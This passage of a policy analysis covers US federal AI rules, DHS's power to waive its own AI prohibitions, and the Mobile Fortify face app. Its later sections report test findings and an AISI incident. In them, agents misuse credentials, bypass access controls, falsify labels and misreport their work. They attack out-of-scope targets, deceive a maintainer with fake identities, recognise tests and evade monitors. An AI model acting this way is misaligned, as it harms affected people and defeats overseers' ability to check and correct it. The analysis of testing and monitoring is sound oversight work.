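Under-reporting is also possible, but the evidence for it is limited. AI Analytics found no answer about independent review for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, and describes agencies as having "said nothing at all". But OMB requires that answer only for deployed uses, so many of the blanks are legitimate. Veterans Affairs alone has about 125 high-impact uses that are not deployed. The register is also a poor place to look for waivers, because it sorts agencies' answers into categories such as "established" and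 "in progress" and has none for "waived". A bigger reason for doubt is that some departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, posted no update in April.

Another reason is that OMB wrote exceptions into several of the practices. Agencies must monitor a system "where feasible", provide a fail-safe "when practicable", offer appeals "when appropriate" and collect feedback "where appropriate". An agency that thinks an appeal would be inappropriate can therefore choose not to offer one without asking its chief AI officer for a waiver. AI Analytics lists 34 high-impact uses for which appeals were not applicable and 10 for which a fail-safe was not. It lists none for testing or the impact assessment, which have no such exceptions. A few of those 44 answers could be waivers misclassified in the register, but the pattern suggests that agencies sometimes rely on the flexible wording where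 they would otherwise need a waiver.

The most underrated explanation seems to be that an agency can be late. Since missing the deadline carries no penalty, an official who can't finish a requirement may report it as unfinished and keep using the AI. AI Analytics counts 90 high-impact uses for which the independent review was in progress, more than twice the 37 for which it was complete. Some of the 90 may not have been in use yet, in which case the agency still had time.

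The clearest case is NASA's, where the agency's one high-impact use still lacked an independent review after the deadline. DOE recorded that same requirement as waived at Los Alamos, where no review was due.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach, and told FedScoop they could show "how risk management implementation is really going". They could, but a rise would be easy to misread. If agencies that had been late without explanation began to file waivers, the count would rise with no change in the amount of testing, and the public would know more about what was missing. If NASA's chief AI officer had waived the review, the agency would have had to give OMB its evidence and the public a reason, neither of which was required to report the review as incomplete.

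## Homeland Security's power to waive its own AI rules

Since September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has allowed its chief AI officer to waive "any requirement of this Directive and implementing policy, including prohibited uses", according to MeriTalk. The directive is the department's own AI policy, Directive 139-08, and the uses it prohibits include arresting someone solely because of an AI system's output. This power is broader than the waiver at Los Alamos, which excused one search tool from one review.

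A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, which includes M-25-21, so the officer can't use the new clause to skip M-25-21's seven practices for high-impact AI. But the officer can now waive the department's protections that appear only in the directive.

### From the January 2025 directive to the revision

DHS issued the first version on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists six things that it barred staff from doing:

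1. relying on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement, civil enforcement or a denial of benefits;
2. using AI to make or support decisions through "unlawful or improper" consideration of traits such as race, religion or disability, or of predicted behavior;
3. improperly profiling, targeting or discriminating against people on the same grounds;
4. using AI for unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring, surveillance or tracking;
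5. sharing data or AI output with outsiders for uses that violate law or policy;
6. using AI in any other way that violates law or policy.

The revised version keeps much of this. The comparison below draws on MeriTalk and on Wilkinson's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

| | January 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers | No clause for waiving the directive's requirements | The chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including a prohibition |
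| Sole reliance on AI | Prohibited for enforcement and benefit denials | Still prohibited, but support functions such as translation don't count as sole reliance |
| Large-scale surveillance | Prohibited if unlawful or improper | Still prohibited, with minimal changes |
| Mandatory human oversight | For AI that affects rights or safety, and AI used for significant or final agency decisions | For high-impact AI |
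| Chief privacy officer | Ensures that AI "does not erode" privacy protections | Ensures that AI "complies" with them |

DHS had already said under Biden that chief AI officers could waive civil rights and privacy risk assessments that impeded law enforcement or national security operations, Axios (2025) reports. The new clause also lets the officer approve a use that the department has banned.

The change to human oversight could affect more systems than the waiver clause does. Under the old wording, DHS had to oversee AI used for significant decisions even if nobody had labeled it as affecting rights or safety. The duty now applies only to high-impact uses, a category that depends on the disputed phrase "principal basis". If an official finds that a use doesn't meet that test, neither the department's own oversight requirement nor the seven practices apply.

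DHS makes such findings often. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, the department's January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Those 46 are about two-fifths of the 110 such determinations recorded across the government, while DHS has about 7 percent of the government's AI uses.

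One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision. This reasoning is unconvincing if officers use the tool to work out whom to look for or where, as its full name, Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, suggests. A wrong address could send officers to the wrong family's home.

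The privacy officer's new duty is also narrower. Suppose an office wants to link two lawful databases, which would let agents trace a person's movements over several years. Under the old wording, the privacy officer could object that the project eroded privacy protections, even if it broke no specific rule. Now the privacy officer has to identify a rule that the project breaks, and if that rule comes from the directive, the chief AI officer can waive it.

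### What the chief AI officer can and cannot lift

DHS's AI systems are subject to law and government-wide policy, including M-25-21, and to the department's own directive, which repeats some of those rules and adds others. The waiver clause applies only to the directive's requirements.

DHS policy prohibits "unlawful or improper" surveillance. The chief AI officer can allow surveillance that is improper but lawful, because only DHS policy prohibits it. The officer can't authorize unlawful surveillance, since a waiver must be consistent with law.

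| Protection | Source | What the chief AI officer would need to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unlawful surveillance and discrimination | Law, repeated in the directive | The officer can't lift it |
| Ban on lawful but improper surveillance | Directive | A departmental waiver |
| Ban on relying solely on AI for an arrest or a denial of benefits | Directive, though other law may limit particular cases | A departmental waiver, where other law allows |
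| Testing and impact assessment of high-impact AI in ordinary systems | M-25-21 | An M-25-21 waiver, which goes to OMB and requires a public summary |
| Human oversight of high-impact AI in ordinary systems | Both | Both waivers |

M-25-21 has no list of banned uses. An AI system that decides by itself who loses a benefit counts as high-impact under the memo, so the agency must test the system, oversee it and usually offer an appeal, but it can then keep using the system. DHS went further by prohibiting sole reliance on AI for these decisions, even when the system had passed its tests. The chief AI officer can waive this prohibition.

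Staff could confuse the two kinds of waiver because the same official grants both. If the officer waived only the directive's human oversight rule for an ordinary high-impact system, the department would still have to provide oversight under M-25-21, but staff who saw a signed waiver might not realize this.

### Intelligence offices and national security systems

The DHS directive covers AI in the department's intelligence elements, such as its Office of Intelligence and Analysis, and in national security systems, but M-25-21 doesn't require the seven practices for either. The directive also covered both in January 2025, according to CDO Magazine.

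The directive uses OMB's definition of high-impact AI, so an intelligence office must provide human oversight when it uses AI as a principal basis for putting someone on a list for closer inspection. OMB only encourages such an office to do so. This is an advantage of the department's policy, but it is also where a waiver would matter most, because once the officer waived the department's requirement, M-25-21 would not require any oversight in its place.

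The same model could therefore be subject to very different safeguards in two DHS offices. If a benefits office used it to flag suspicious applications, the chief AI officer would need an M-25-21 waiver to drop the human oversight requirement, and would have to justify the decision to OMB. If an analyst on a classified network used it to flag suspicious travelers, a departmental waiver might be enough.

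Intelligence offices would still be subject to the Constitution, federal statutes and NSPM-11's ban on unlawful or unauthorized surveillance. If OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems have finished their governance policy, it would also count as government-wide policy, and a DHS waiver would have to be consistent with it. Until such a policy applies, the directive may contain the most specific rules on human oversight for these systems.

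### The objections to the waiver clause

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that the chief AI officer could waive a prohibition with no expiration date, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and without telling Congress or the public.

The clause requires the officer to coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances, and document the technical and operational reasons for the exception. These conditions would make a waiver harder to grant on a whim and would leave a record for the department's inspector general. But coordination is weaker than the independent review Bowman wants, because officials who must only be consulted can object to a waiver but can't stop it.

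Officials who object may also risk removal from their posts. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes reports that DHS ordered staff to label certain privacy assessments as drafts so that it could withhold them from the public. The department reportedly removed several career privacy and records officials at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) who questioned whether the orders were legal. If those reports are right, their successors have a reason to keep quiet when the chief AI officer consults them.

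Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called the clause "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through". She expects any competent chief AI officer to be able to explain away a conflict with other policies. She probably underrates the limit on waiving the seven practices, because M-25-21 has its own terms for waiving them, and a clever justification under the directive would not satisfy those terms. If anything, she understates the officer's freedom to waive the department's own prohibitions, because there is no conflict to explain away where no outside rule covers the same ground.

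A defender of the clause could reply that DHS wrote these prohibitions and can repeal them whenever it likes. An exception for one system, with written reasons, does less damage than repeal and may be better than a rigid ban that staff quietly ignore in an emergency. The argument for flexibility is fair, but a waiver leaves the prohibition in the published text after it has stopped applying to a particular system, whereas anyone who compares two versions of the directive can see a repeal.

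DHS included a narrower emergency exception in its 2023 directive on face recognition. The chief information officer could provisionally approve a use in exigent circumstances, with notice to the privacy and civil rights offices. The department then had to begin the normal compliance work within 30 days, according to the text quoted by HSToday.

The clause attracted attention partly because of an ICE contract. Wilkinson reports that in September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for work that would enable the agency to monitor 1 million people and identify potential crime or fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would check any AI used under the contract for consistency with Directive 139-08. This implies that the directive applies, but leaves open whether the chief AI officer might waive it. Neither Wilkinson nor MeriTalk reports DHS explaining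 why it wanted the clause, and there is no public evidence that the officer has used it.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people, is the clearest test of both layers. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the image to matching systems run by CBP. According to Biometric Update, it can also send fingerprints and photographs of documents. The app may return the person's name and sometimes their immigration status. The databases behind it hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

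DHS's January 2026 inventory listed the app once for ICE and once for CBP and classed it as high-impact both times, so DHS did not avoid the rules by labeling it low-risk. Both agencies had been using the app since May 2025.

The practices in M-24-10 had applied since December 2024, but OMB rescinded them in April 2025, and the new ones weren't due until April 2026. ICE launched the app during that gap without completing the new practices, so it probably missed no deadline.

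By January 2026, agents had used the app for eight months and ICE still had five pieces of work unfinished, according to FedScoop:

- It was still working on the impact assessment.
- It had not identified the app's potential impacts.
- It had not finished its procedures for monitoring harm.
- It had no appropriate fail-safe.
- It had no process for people to appeal.

None of these can have been in place at the launch. The record on testing is less complete. MeriTalk quotes a DHS statement that ICE doesn't own the app's AI models and "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. CBP or the vendor, NEC, may have tested them, but M-25-21 requires an agency to test even a model it can't inspect. Tests at an airport desk would also be a poor substitute for tests on the street, where lighting is worse and people may not be facing the camera.

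To keep using the app after the April 2026 deadline, ICE had to complete the required practices, get a waiver or have the use certified as a pilot. According to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, officials had already told reporters that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. That number is hard to reconcile with a limited pilot. FedScoop still described the app as in use that April, but DHS did not post an update until mid-July. It is unclear whether ICE has completed the five items or whether the chief AI officer has waived any.

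The directive's ban on sole reliance raises a separate question about how agents use a match. In a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), privacy and civil liberties groups objected that ICE was treating the app's result as a definitive determination of immigration status. According to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, a later report by Mijente and two other advocacy groups makes the same charge and adds that officers could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen.

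DHS says the app is lawful and supports accurate checks of identity and immigration status. Officials say it has reduced detentions of people who are in the country legally. Both sides could be partly right, since an app can be more accurate on average than an agent's guess and still be wrong about a particular person. Without published test results, nobody outside the department can estimate how often it is wrong.

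If agents let a match override a birth certificate, DHS will have trouble showing that the match wasn't the sole basis for the detention. The chief AI officer could now waive the ban on using a Mobile Fortify match as the sole basis, although agents would still need legal grounds to detain someone. ICE would also still need the impact assessment and appeal process that M-25-21 requires, unless the officer issued a second waiver on OMB's terms. The public might never learn about the first waiver, though it should eventually see a summary of the second.

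More people may soon depend on these rules. An ICE privacy document describes a version of the app for local police who work under ICE's authority, and Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* says it could reach more than 1,000 agencies. After an officer submits a photograph, the app would display either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from ICE. The document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, one day before ICE's privacy office approved it. ICE would keep its duties when local police use the app, because both M-25-21 and the directive cover AI used on the department's behalf.

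### The July inventory

DHS's update came more than three months after the deadline. The department had been partially shut down for more than 50 days when FedScoop surveyed agencies in April, which may explain some of the delay.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes a mixture of better disclosure and missing explanations.

| Use | What changed | What DHS disclosed |
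|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity checks for travelers | No longer high-impact | No reason, and CBP erased its earlier risk management answers |
| A visa database search with face recognition | No longer high-impact | A reason: the output is not a principal basis for any decision |
| ICE's license plate tool | Moved from deployed back to pilot | No reason, and ICE erased answers that had read "in-progress" |
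| ICE's translation tool | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed | The vendor, risks and mitigations, and a start date of June 2025 |
| A screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration | Became high-impact | Risk management answers, with appeals marked not applicable |
| ICE's "Hurricane Score" | Retired after seven years | Nothing that FedScoop reports about the reason |

The license plate tool is the most worrying of these. By July it had been operational for about 10 months, since September 2025. Changing a tool's label doesn't limit its scale or duration, so the seven practices still apply unless ICE shrank the program and the chief AI officer certified it. Bowman thought the travelers' identity tool might be worse, because CBP had done the risk management work and then deleted the evidence. The work may still exist inside the agency, but the public can no longer check whether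 it supported the new label.

ICE has retired two tools, which is better news, at least for the people they scored. One, the Hurricane Score, rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other scored job applicants' résumés, and ICE had begun using it in January while still testing it. The April rule may have prompted both decisions, though ICE may have had other reasons.

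In these cases DHS used determinations and a pilot label to exempt systems from the minimum practices, and FedScoop reports no waivers under M-25-21. The department was already downgrading systems before Trump returned to office. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that DHS first classified a third of the AI uses in its 2024 inventory as affecting rights or safety, then lowered the ratings of several immigration tools, which reduced the share to about a fifth.

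The inventory also omits some systems altogether. The Mijente report counts more than 60 AI uses on a DHS list that the public can't see. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a count of their waivers on withheld uses, but nothing in the published accounts of the revised directive suggests that DHS must publish even that for its departmental waivers.

### Promoter and gatekeeper

The chief AI officer who decides on these waivers is also responsible for getting AI into use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on M-25-21 calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates", but it asks them both to promote lower-risk AI and to mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI. These two tasks would be compatible if everyone agreed which systems belonged in each group. But the officer can overrule a system's classification, certify pilots and grant waivers, and so partly decides which task applies to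 which systems.

DHS combined the roles before the White House issued that description. Under the January 2025 directive, the officer led AI governance and oversight and also set priorities for deploying AI (Edwards, 2025, *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition*). One advantage of combining them is that someone who knows what the department is trying to build can spot a risk early and is more likely to be present when an office proposes a new tool. A separate overseer with no stake in adoption might reject useful systems because nobody would blame them for the delay.

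Those advantages are strongest for ordinary decisions, such as how to test a translation tool, and much weaker for prohibited uses. If an office asks to use a banned form of surveillance, the officer has to weigh a project that would advance the department's AI goals against the rights of people who have no part in the decision and may never learn of it. The officer's technical expertise helps in judging whether the system works, but not much in deciding whether the department should make an exception to its own ban.

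Oddly, the officer also appears to face fewer procedural requirements when lifting a departmental ban on a form of surveillance than when excusing a high-impact tool from collecting public comments. The officer must follow M-25-21's full waiver procedure, including a report to OMB, to waive the comment requirement, but apparently needs only to coordinate with colleagues and document the reasons to lift a ban. DHS could correct this without giving up flexibility by requiring the privacy and civil rights offices to agree to any waiver of a prohibition, and by making each one expire after a fixed period.

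## Which systems are most exposed to misalignment, and what the required tests would show

If Homeland Security let immigration officers rely solely on Mobile Fortify, the main danger would be a wrong match. An AI agent with an administrator's login can also make errors, and it can do things nobody asked for, such as using someone else's password to open a folder it needs.

OMB's 15 presumed high-impact categories don't separate these risks, and M-25-21 has no criteria for exposure to misalignment. The four below are a working set with no official status:

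1. the model can plan and act over many steps;
2. it holds tools or credentials;
3. its errors are costly or hard to reverse;
4. people cannot easily check its work.

A system's ability to plan and its access determine how far it could get if it pursued the wrong aim. It could do more damage before someone stopped it if its errors are serious and its work is hard to check. Counting how many criteria a system meets would be misleading, because a system that can't plan and has no access to anything has little exposure to misalignment, however harmful its mistakes.

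### Evidence for the four criteria

Recent models can work alone for many hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and gave models the single goal of taking control of its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models were doing what AISI had asked, so this is evidence of ability, not of misalignment. But an agent that works for 15 hours makes many choices that nobody has reviewed, and any of them could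 depart from what its users wanted.

A system with access to tools and data can carry out a bad choice that a chat-only model could only suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Astra used simulated tools to redo the last turn of 54,218 past tasks, taken from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. An automated monitor flagged 34 of these turns, or 0.063 percent, for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking the user. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls by writing directly to the database.

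GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks, so the newer model did better overall. But the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials.

Each lapse matters more where errors do more harm, although higher stakes don't make misalignment more likely. OpenAI also tested models in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions designed to produce mistakes. Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0 percent of the tests for that problem, and Astra in 6.8 percent. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 7.4 and 4.3 percent. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which stayed between 4 and 5 percent. An agency can often recover a mistaken payment, but it can't recall medical records once an agent has sent them to the wrong person.

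The last criterion matters because a model can misreport its own work. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave models a simulated research task that included labeling data. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or withheld corrections. Faking a label is much faster than checking one, and the same is true of much government paperwork, such as sorting thousands of case files by topic.

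### AISI's agents on the live internet

The clearest evidence of misaligned behavior comes from an accident during testing. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade one of its maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

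Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish the task AISI had set, but by means AISI did not intend. That fits the definition of misalignment, although AISI could not establish to what extent the agent treated the people it contacted as part of a fictional exercise.

The test conditions made this behavior more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going beyond the permitted limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Scientific American notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's isolated test environment. The agents that breached the AI model-sharing platform Hugging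 Face that same month had escaped from one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

The choice of model also seems to matter. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21 percent of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with about 3 percent of Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. But two agencies that deploy agents with the same tools for the same job could still face quite different risks if they bought different models.

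### The simulated repeat

AISI then built a simulation based on these attacks and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before the model's public release. The simulation could not reach any real system, and AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

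OpenAI gives a lower figure for what appears to be the same evaluation, 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, and it is unclear why the two differ. OpenAI also reports that Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs when AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. An agency could copy that precaution with very little effort, by listing what an agent may not touch instead of assuming that it will infer the limits. The agency would still need other protection against the remaining cases.

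Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. AISI's simulation replied with an automated message telling it to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Human oversight requires a person to answer, so an agency whose agent sends its questions to an unattended mailbox could get the same result.

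Neither AISI test involved a US federal deployment, and an agency would normally buy these models with their safeguards on. OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block this kind of attack. But a filter for hacking would not stop the loan agent from asking applicants for documents they had already sent, because each request looks harmless.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried at least sometimes to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, by doing something out of scope or explicitly prohibited to reach the goal. AISI's agents had a hard task, a clear measure of success and incomplete rules. A benefits office that told an agent to clear an impossible backlog by Friday would create similar conditions.

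### An image classifier by comparison

Veterans Affairs uses AI to help clinicians review breast exams. The simplest tool of this kind would score how suspicious an image looks. Such a tool can be dangerous. If 10,000 women have scans, 60 have cancer, and the tool misses a tenth of the cancers, six women could be falsely reassured.

But the tool has little scope for misalignment because it only scores images. It can't try another method when an image is hard to read, or alter a patient's record to make its results look better. It could learn the wrong pattern, for instance by treating images from one hospital's scanner as suspicious because that hospital sees more cancer patients. This resembles misalignment, since the developers wanted it to recognize tumors, but it would show up as ordinary errors on images from other hospitals.

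Ordinary testing works well for this tool. The department knows which past patients turned out to have cancer, so it can run the tool on their images and count the misses. The classifier also has no way to behave better during the test than in the clinic.

A large language model would have almost as little scope if an agency used it only to score images and gave it no tools. Exposure therefore depends on the deployment as well as the model. The table applies the four criteria to systems from the earlier examples.

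| System | Acts over many steps? | Holds tools or credentials? | Costly or irreversible errors? | Hard to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier for breast exams | No | No | Yes | Partly, though a clinician can look at the same image |
| Mobile Fortify | No | Only a fixed search of databases | Yes | Yes, for an officer on the street |
| Invented tool that ranks 1,000 job applicants | No | No | Yes, for good applicants it ranks low | Yes, because nobody reads 950 of the files |
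| Invented loan agent | Yes | It reads files and writes to applicants | Yes, though an appeal could reverse some | Partly, because officers see its drafts but may not see its messages |
| Berkeley accelerator agent | Yes | Yes, with an operator's approval for changes | Yes | Partly, because the operator sees each script first |
| Invented agent that administers staff accounts | Yes | An administrator's login | Yes, if it exposes private records | Yes, if nobody reviews its changes |

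The account agent is the most exposed because it meets all four criteria and nobody has to approve what it does. The applicant-ranking tool could do serious harm that is hard to notice, but it can only produce a ranking. Copilot Studio has no row in the table because staff could use it to build almost any of the agents listed there.

### What ordinary testing would find

Suppose the lending agency tests its loan agent by querying it and observing the outputs, which OMB accepts for models that an agency can't inspect. Staff give it 500 old applications and compare its drafts with the decisions experienced officers made. They find that it misread the applicant's income in 15 of the applications, and they can fix the problem or have someone check every income figure.

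The required tests would probably miss the agent's needless requests for documents. The tests have no backlog to reduce and no applicants to reply, so the agent has neither a reason nor an opportunity to misbehave during them.

To find the problem, the agency could simulate a month of work. It would give the agent the manager's instruction to reduce the backlog, let it write to simulated applicants, and record every message and decision. M-25-21 allows this, and might require it if the phrase "expected real-world outcomes" is read strictly. But an agency that had run only the 500 files could reasonably claim to have complied, since it had queried the system and observed the outputs.

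Testers would also need to look beyond the agent's final answer. OpenAI measured how often its models misled users about their work at the end of coding tasks, for example by claiming to have run a check that they had not run. One model, Sol, did this about four times as often as another, Astra, on tasks OpenAI chose because they were likely to provoke it. A tester who read only the final answer might record such a task as a success.

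Even a well-designed test can miss rare behavior. If an agent did something seriously objectionable at the rate OpenAI measured for Astra, 0.063 percent of tasks, a test of 100 tasks would have about a 6 percent chance of catching it at least once. The agency would need to test roughly 4,800 tasks for a 95 percent chance. An office whose staff gave the agent 10,000 tasks a day could expect about six such actions daily. OpenAI warns that its figure is not a direct measure of risk outside the company, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

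### Tests that give a model a chance to misbehave

Tests for misalignment usually put a model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish the task, and then record whether it breaks the rule. The table shows results from four OpenAI tests and from AISI's simulation. In all five, the models ran without their normal safeguards.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
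|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model has just refused to allow an action | Retrying the action or getting around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error | Looking for a way past it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task has an easier, forbidden target nearby | Attacking the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions from other agents | Following them | 52% | 0% |
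| AISI's security challenge appears to have internet access | Completing an attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The access-denied result is probably the most relevant to agencies, because federal computer systems contain many access barriers. Most situations in that test were low-stakes, and other controls would have stopped many of the attempts. Still, the better of the two models tried to get past the barrier in about a fifth of runs. The loan agent would never show this behavior in a test that gave it only files it was allowed to open.

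OpenAI's four tests favor Astra, while AISI's favors Sol. Skill may explain part of the difference, because AISI counted completed attacks and a weaker model might try one and fail. Skill probably doesn't explain all of it, since Help Net Security reports that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate. OpenAI's training, which penalized cheating across many tasks, may also have taught Astra to avoid an obvious forbidden target but not to resist a less familiar temptation. An agency that relied on only one of these tests could pick the wrong model for its purpose.

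Running such tests need not be very expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's simulated network cost $168, so 100 runs at that price would cost about $16,800. Most office tasks are far shorter and would probably cost less to test. Building a convincing simulation and finding people who can interpret the results would be harder, especially for an agency without enough staff to complete its impact assessments on time.

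### When a model recognizes a test

Even a well-designed test may give the wrong answer if the model recognizes that it is being evaluated and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 showed it in 27.7 percent at the high setting. Because awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for its tests, it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment either way.

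As a simplified example, suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4 percent of the tasks it treats as real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the agency's tests, the agency will measure a violation rate of 2 percent. If a newer version recognizes 95 percent of them, the measured rate will drop to 0.2 percent, even though the agent behaves the same in actual use. The agency would then have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no violations in 100 trials.

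Actual models are harder to interpret because a model can mention that it may be in a test without changing what it does, and can recognize a test without writing anything about it. OpenAI tried to allow for this in its simulation of employees' coding tasks by removing the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that Astra's advantage on those tasks is real, but the filtering can't account for awareness that never appears in the written reasoning.

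Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could get hurt, the 29.2 percent figure would overstate the danger. This is only partly reassuring, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding what they were allowed to do. An agent that makes this mistake on an agency's live network could do real damage.

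Agencies' large archives of real cases give them an advantage over most outside testers. OpenAI built its coding simulation from past work, and Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of those tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests. The tests differ in other ways too, so realism may not explain the whole gap. Still, a lending agency would probably learn more by replaying last year's applications, with the original messages and delays, than by writing obviously artificial test questions.

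Monitoring an agent in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, and M-25-21 requires it for high-impact uses, but it has to target the right behavior. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's out-of-scope actions as they happen.

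Developers also monitor agents by reading their written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has seen this mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the results don't show that Astra hides things in normal use. They still weaken the argument that a test can be skipped because someone will read the logs later.

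Limits on what an agent can do work regardless of its test results. An account agent that can reset passwords but can't open personnel files will not leak those files. An agency could set that limit on the day it deploys the agent, before it has solved the harder testing problems.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Few agencies could build all these tests themselves, so outside evaluations matter. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had by then spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models for abilities relevant to national security, such as those in cyber operations, chemistry and biology.

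In July 2025 CAISI also looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. It found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

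An agency that gives an agent access to its accounts needs this kind of testing, and few could do it as well as CAISI. But a hijacking test covers an agent that follows an attacker's aims, and an agent that misbehaves without an attacker requires a different test. A capability evaluation doesn't test for that either, because it measures what a model can do when asked. CAISI also tested OpenAI's own product, so its results would not cover an agent that an agency had connected to its loan files and given its own instructions.

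*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new federal process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI and how people use it, but reports that many details are confidential. The testing methods ordered under NSPM-11 could help civilian agencies too, if officials publish them. Secret results would be of little use to a chief AI officer at a lending agency, who needs to know which model to buy and what to test before staff use it.

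### System cards

Agencies must already ask vendors of language models for model cards, system cards or similar documents. The card for GPT-6 Astra contains evidence that no lending agency could produce, including the replay of 54,218 tasks and the tests by AISI and Apollo. OpenAI also disclosed unfavorable results, such as the drop in monitorability.

An official has to read such a card closely to get much out of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary published the same day, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor and harder to monitor. It leaves out AISI's finding that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets. A procurement officer who read only the summary would miss the result most relevant to an agent with internet access.

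Cards can also change after release. OpenAI revised Astra's card three times in its first month. A revision six days after the release added a warning that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An agency that had saved only the original version would not have that warning.

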